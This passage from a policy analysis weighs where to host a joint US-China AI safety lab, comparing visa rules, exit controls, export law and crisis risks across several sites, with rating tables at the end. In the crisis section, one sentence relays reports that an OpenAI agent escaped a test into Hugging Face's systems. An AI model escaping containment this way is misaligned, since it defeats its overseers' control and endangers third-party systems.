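Large conferences are a better guide to how ordinary researchers fare, because thousands of them need visas at once. NeurIPS (2025) added a second site in Mexico City, with about 500 places, partly because some people had struggled to get visas in earlier years. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in Montreal in August 2025 and held a second event in Guangzhou for authors who might not get Canadian visas. Authors who could not reach Montreal had to present in Guangzhou, since IJCAI offered no online option. The second site let them publish but not meet the people in Montreal in person, and a lab with one campus for each nationality would separate its researchers in the same way.

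Moving to Europe did not solve the visa problem. At IJCAI 2026 in Bremen, China had the most registrations of any country, with 669 or 26 per cent of the total, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Its reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the conference hall. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the gap to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou. The organisers gave no attendance count, so the number of refusals is unknown.

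American law can cause trouble for a conference even when it meets outside the United States, as a dispute over NeurIPS showed in March 2026. The main 2026 conference is in Sydney, but the foundation that runs it is in California. On 23 March the foundation published a handbook that linked to a broad US sanctions database. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that this appeared to ban papers from dozens of Chinese organisations and their collaborators. The China Association for Science and Technology called for a boycott and withdrew travel funding. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the association accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

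NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and returned to its earlier policy within four days. The association still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when assessing scientists. One Chinese researcher told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers, for fear of harming their careers.

Chinese researchers do not always follow such signals. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI from its top category before the Bremen conference, yet Chinese researchers submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total. But a lower rating is a much milder warning than a boycott, and officials could identify Chinese staff at the lab more easily than they could identify everyone who contributed to 4,000 papers.

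The lab's founders should choose where to register it as carefully as where to locate it, because an American charity with an office in Geneva could face the same trouble as NeurIPS.

### Switzerland

The US and Chinese governments already send officials to Geneva to discuss AI, and held their first official talks on it there in May 2024. In July 2026 the city hosted a UN dialogue on AI governance for all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level. At another UN summit in Geneva that week, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models.

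Switzerland treats Chinese and American applicants for work permits much alike. It set a quota of 8,500 permits in 2025 for skilled workers from most countries outside Europe, and an employer normally has to show that it could not find a suitable Swiss or EU candidate. A treaty-based lab could avoid both. Under an agreement with each international organisation, Switzerland gives the organisation's staff a special identity card that also serves as their residence permit. The lab's founders could negotiate such an agreement, and the treaty creating the lab could also help its staff visit the United States.

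Switzerland has no national clearance scheme like Britain's ATAS. *Knowledge Security in Switzerland* (Sudan, 2025), a report for the Swiss universities' umbrella body, finds gaps in the law on screening individuals. Universities have filled some of these gaps themselves. ETH Zurich, the country's leading technical university, tightened its screening rules in October 2024.

CEIAS's *Switzerland* (2026), a study by a Slovak think tank, explains that ETH's checks apply to jobs and visiting stays as well as degrees. They cover applied research from "technology readiness level 4", the stage at which a technology works in a laboratory. ETH's list of institutions that trigger closer checks includes 22 Chinese universities, among them Harbin Institute of Technology. C, the postdoc with a first degree from Harbin, would have to pass these checks to work on test software at ETH, though a theoretical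 project might fall below level 4.

ETH decides case by case, so a listed degree does not lead to automatic refusal. Swissinfo's *Swiss universities seek to stem tech espionage after Iranian scandal* reports that ETH had rejected just over 80 of about 1,250 applications reviewed under the new system by October 2025, or roughly 6 to 7 per cent, and that EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, refused 48 applicants that year. The subject can matter a great deal. An ETH spokesperson told Swissinfo in 2024 that the university had to reject people from sanctioned military-related universities who wanted to take a master's in cyber security. C should therefore expect more difficulty with a project on cyberattacks than with one on biased answers.

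An independent lab could avoid ETH's rules for now. The University of Zurich, next door to ETH, had no comparable rules when Bloomberg reported on the issue in 2024. But Sudan's working group wants a national coordination centre and common criteria. Universities would share files on high-risk applicants, and a candidate rejected by one could not apply to another. Günther Dissertori, who chaired the group, becomes president of ETH in January 2027 (Swiss Federal Council's *Günther Dissertori to become the new president of ETH Zurich* (2026)), so the plan has an influential supporter. The founders should use their agreement with Switzerland to settle who vets the lab's staff, rather than rely on a gap in the rules.

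Americans face little legal or physical risk in Switzerland. The US State Department has usually rated the country level 1, the lowest of its four travel-risk levels. D, the China-born American, would mainly need to follow the disclosure rules for American grants.

Zurich is one of Europe's main centres of AI research. ETH and EPFL helped train Apertus, an open language model released in 2025, on a large public supercomputer, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have staff in the city. Geneva has fewer AI researchers but is less than an hour by train from EPFL. A treaty lab could also be outside Geneva, since the Bank for International Settlements has similar legal protections in Basel.

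Washington could still pressure the lab by restricting its chip supply. A US rule of January 2025 left Switzerland off the list of close partners with unrestricted access to advanced AI chips, although the Trump administration cancelled the rule that May. Swissinfo has also described the risk that Beijing might blacklist Swiss institutions. Swiss neutrality would offer only partial protection in a crisis. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and CERN, on the Swiss border, ended cooperation with Russian institutes. A treaty that protected individual contracts would be safer than neutrality alone.

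### Singapore

Chinese and American researchers would probably find it easiest to start work in Singapore. Both can visit without a visa, and Chinese citizens have been able to do so for up to 30 days since February 2024. A two-year job needs an Employment Pass. Singapore has no public equivalent of ATAS and publishes no list of suspect universities, so C's degree would not automatically cause trouble.

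Most applicants for the pass need 40 points. They get some for salary and qualifications, and more if few of the employer's professional staff share their nationality. This favours a lab that recruits from many countries over one with mostly Chinese staff. Applicants paid at least S$22,500 a month (about US$17,000) were exempt from the points test in 2025. The lab might use that exemption for a few senior people, but a postdoc like C would normally earn less.

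Officials can also act on intelligence they do not publish. In 2017 Singapore cancelled the permanent residence of Huang Jing, a China-born American professor at its best-known school of public policy. The government said Huang had worked with foreign intelligence agents to influence its policy. Huang denied this, and the government never named the country. D has a similar background, but Huang's work was in foreign policy, and one expulsion is weak evidence about the risk to a computer scientist who tests models.

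Singapore has two strong technical universities and its own AI Safety Institute, and many Chinese and American technology companies have offices there. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether AI agents leak data during 12 realistic tasks. It also mentions a testing exercise with participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. The institute therefore has experience with low-risk joint work, which a new lab could continue with a team of Americans and Chinese.

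Singapore leans toward the United States on technology. It belongs to the official network of AI testing bodies that includes the United States but not China, and to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. In 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. A lab with Chinese staff and a large cluster of American chips could expect close attention from Singaporean and American officials.

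China can put pressure on Singapore too. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan, and kept them for two months. Beijing used the dispute to object to Singapore's military ties with Taiwan. Singapore got the vehicles back without cutting those ties, which suggests that it can withstand moderate pressure, though a war over Taiwan would be a far harder test.

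The case of Manus, which was by then based in Singapore, showed that working there would not protect Chinese staff when they went home. But Beijing may be less suspicious of a post in Singapore than of one in Britain or the United States, so B, the Beijing professor, might find it easier to get leave.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE competes openly for foreign AI researchers. Chinese and American citizens can both visit without arranging a visa in advance, and scientists can apply for a ten-year residence permit. No known rule bars graduates of particular Chinese universities. But Emirati immigration officers rarely explain their decisions, so the lack of a published rule is only modestly reassuring.

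Researchers from both China and the United States already work in Abu Dhabi's small AI community, so the lab's founders would not have to build a research base from nothing. The city has the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Eric Xing, who was born in China and taught at Carnegie Mellon, became its president in 2021. Abu Dhabi also has the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon language models, and G42, a large AI company.

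The main difficulty with Abu Dhabi is Washington's influence. G42, an Emirati AI company, announced in 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, and it removed Chinese equipment to keep access to American technology. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company. In 2026 the United States relaxed its limits on AI chips for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline on MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). American officials who approve chips on condition that they do not benefit China would probably object if the lab's Chinese staff had access to the machines. The lab might get more computing power in Abu Dhabi than in Geneva, but its Chinese staff might not be able to use it.

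Americans also face legal risks. In 2021 three former US intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges that they had supplied hacking services to an Emirati company without American licences. A cyber-testing team partly funded by the UAE should get advice on American law before it starts work. Emirati security law is also severe. In 2018 a court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying, which he denied. The UAE pardoned him within a week, after strong British pressure.

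The State Department had warned Americans about possible missile and drone attacks on the UAE for years before the 2026 conflict. Few of the other possible sites face a comparable physical danger. In a crisis between Washington and Beijing, the UAE would also find it difficult to resist an American demand to remove Chinese staff, because it needs American chips and protection.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong looks like a natural compromise because it has strong universities and separate immigration rules from mainland China. Americans can visit for 90 days without a visa, and there are work schemes for both foreigners and mainland professionals. The city does not exclude people with degrees from the Seven Sons. CEIAS found that ETH and other Swiss universities continued joint projects with Hong Kong institutions while restricting some of their work with the mainland.

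Mainland researchers still need permission to travel to Hong Kong. China's 2013 exit law counts a journey there from the mainland as leaving the country, so an exit ban on A or B would apply at the Hong Kong border. But Beijing has less reason to fear losing someone to Hong Kong than to Zurich. A university could also call B back at short notice, which might make it more willing to grant leave.

American law removes much of Hong Kong's advantage as a middle ground. An executive order in 2020 ended the city's separate treatment, and the United States has treated it as part of China under its export rules since that December. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access to its API from places it doesn't support, including Hong Kong and mainland China. A lab in Hong Kong could study Chinese models and openly available American ones, but it would struggle to get access to an unreleased American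 model.

Hong Kong's security laws are a further deterrent. The national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020 applies to foreigners, and police can stop people under investigation from leaving. A local law of 2024 extended the definition of state secrets to include some information about technology and economic development, which could conceivably cover a test result on a Chinese company's model. In late 2024 the State Department put Hong Kong at level 2 of its travel warnings because of arbitrary enforcement of local laws.

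Hong Kong would probably admit C without difficulty, but C would face an additional danger there, because C now lives beyond the reach of Chinese police and would lose that protection. D might find the risk acceptable for a short university visit, but less acceptable for a two-year job involving confidential models.

### Shanghai and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Shanghai is the only one of these sites where A and B could work without leaving China. It also has an excellent research base, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, and two leading universities, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The laboratory belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that represents China in international discussions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to concerns about AI safety among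 a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s.

Many foreign experts visit Shanghai. The city's World AI Conference in July 2026 had 432 foreign guest speakers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Short visits have become easier for many nationalities. PRICAI's *Visa to China*, a guide for attendees of an AI conference in Guangzhou, lists 54 countries whose citizens can enter for 30 days without a visa and 55 whose citizens can stay for 240 hours in transit. Americans have been able to use the transit scheme, but a job at the lab would require a work permit.

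China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July; it was still only a proposal a year earlier. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO operates outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

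WAICO could sponsor a research lab, though it is not one itself. Chinese officials would then have a strong reason to let A and B take part, and the commerce ministry has already promised to ease some technology exports between members. But the lab would lose American participation. The United States has not joined WAICO, and an agency wary of paying for research with a Chinese university is unlikely to fund work at an organisation China founded. American developers would be reluctant to lend it models for the same reason.

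An American could still join a Shanghai lab and be paid by it, but would face legal restrictions. US citizens need a licence to help with some military and advanced chip work in China, wherever their employer is based. Under the planned ban, a researcher could not keep a National Science Foundation grant while holding a post at a restricted body. A host that is acceptable today might also become restricted later. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped to organise the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, and a year later the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List.

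The State Department lowered its warning for mainland China from level 3 to level 2 in November 2024 but continued to mention exit bans. China's detention of the American analyst Min Zin in June 2026 probably worried potential recruits. The risk to any one American scientist is probably small, but it is harder to accept for someone who will handle Chinese companies' secrets every day, because an ordinary disagreement about what the lab may publish could become a criminal matter.

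### How export rules follow American technology

A lab in a neutral country would still be subject to American export law. If an American company sends controlled source code or unpublished technical information to Zurich, US law treats this as an export to Switzerland. If a colleague there shows it to C, the law generally treats that as a second export, to China, because C is a Chinese citizen. This "deemed re-export" can happen through a conversation or a glance at a screen, and it may need its own licence. University of Zurich's *Fundamentals of Export Control* tells staff that American rules can reach US citizens and US-origin technology abroad, and EPFL's *Export Control* warns that even informal exchanges of unpublished knowledge may count as exports. So C could work in Zurich more easily than in California, but could not see much more controlled American code there.

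Washington can also stop a model from leaving the United States. Tanner and colleagues cite a July 2026 article by their co-author Cameron Kerry about a Trump administration embargo on Anthropic's latest models. The founders should therefore ask for a general licence that names the lab and its Chinese staff before they choose a building. China's Export Control Law of 2020 similarly covers supplying controlled items to foreigners as well as shipping them abroad, so an American in Shanghai could not freely examine every Chinese system either.

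### The sites compared

Chinese scholars still take part in events in Washington, and Xue Lan spoke at a Capitol Hill meeting on AI risks in April 2026 (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But a computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University had become very hard to find. In Britain, an independent lab could hire C without ATAS clearance. In Canada, the court ruling on another Seven Sons graduate could count against C's application.

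The crisis test is the hardest to judge because no AI lab has been through such a crisis. Tsinghua's CISS, a Chinese centre for security studies, argues that the obstacles to cooperation between the US and China are more political than technical, and warns against new sanctions just before talks. It also cites reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped to contain it. An accident of this kind might make both governments value a joint lab, but a blockade of Taiwan would probably end one wherever it was located.

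All the entries in the two tables below are judgements. "Good" means most researchers would probably have no serious trouble, "fair" means the result depends on the person or the lab's legal status, and "poor" means many would be unable or unwilling to go. The ratings for Switzerland assume a treaty-based lab, and the ratings for Britain assume an independent lab with no students.

| Site | Entry for Chinese researchers | Exit from China | Work for Americans | Safe return | Crisis |
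|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Singapore | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| UAE | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Hong Kong | Good | Fair | Poor | Good for Chinese, fair for Americans | Poor |
| Shanghai | Good | Good, as none is needed | Poor | Good for Chinese, poor for Americans | Poor |
| United States | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor for Chinese, good for Americans | Poor |
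| Britain | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Canada | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |

The second table gives each researcher's prospects of taking up the two-year post. It assumes that the lab's own panel has approved them.

| Site | A, company engineer | B, Beijing professor | C, postdoc with a Harbin degree | D, China-born American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Only if Beijing agrees | Likely if the university grants leave | Likely | Likely |
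| Singapore | Only if Beijing agrees | Likely if the university grants leave | Likely | Likely |
| UAE | Only if Beijing agrees, with little access to American chips | Possible | Likely, with the same limit on chips | Possible, after legal advice |
| Hong Kong | Possible, but needs exit approval | Likely | Easy to enter, but risky | Possible, but risky |
| Shanghai | Likely | Likely | Easy to enter, but might not be able to leave | Unlikely while D holds federal grants |
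| United States | Unlikely | Uncertain | Unlikely on a J visa, possible on a work visa | Likely |
| Britain | Only if Beijing agrees | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Canada | Unlikely | Possible | Uncertain | Likely |
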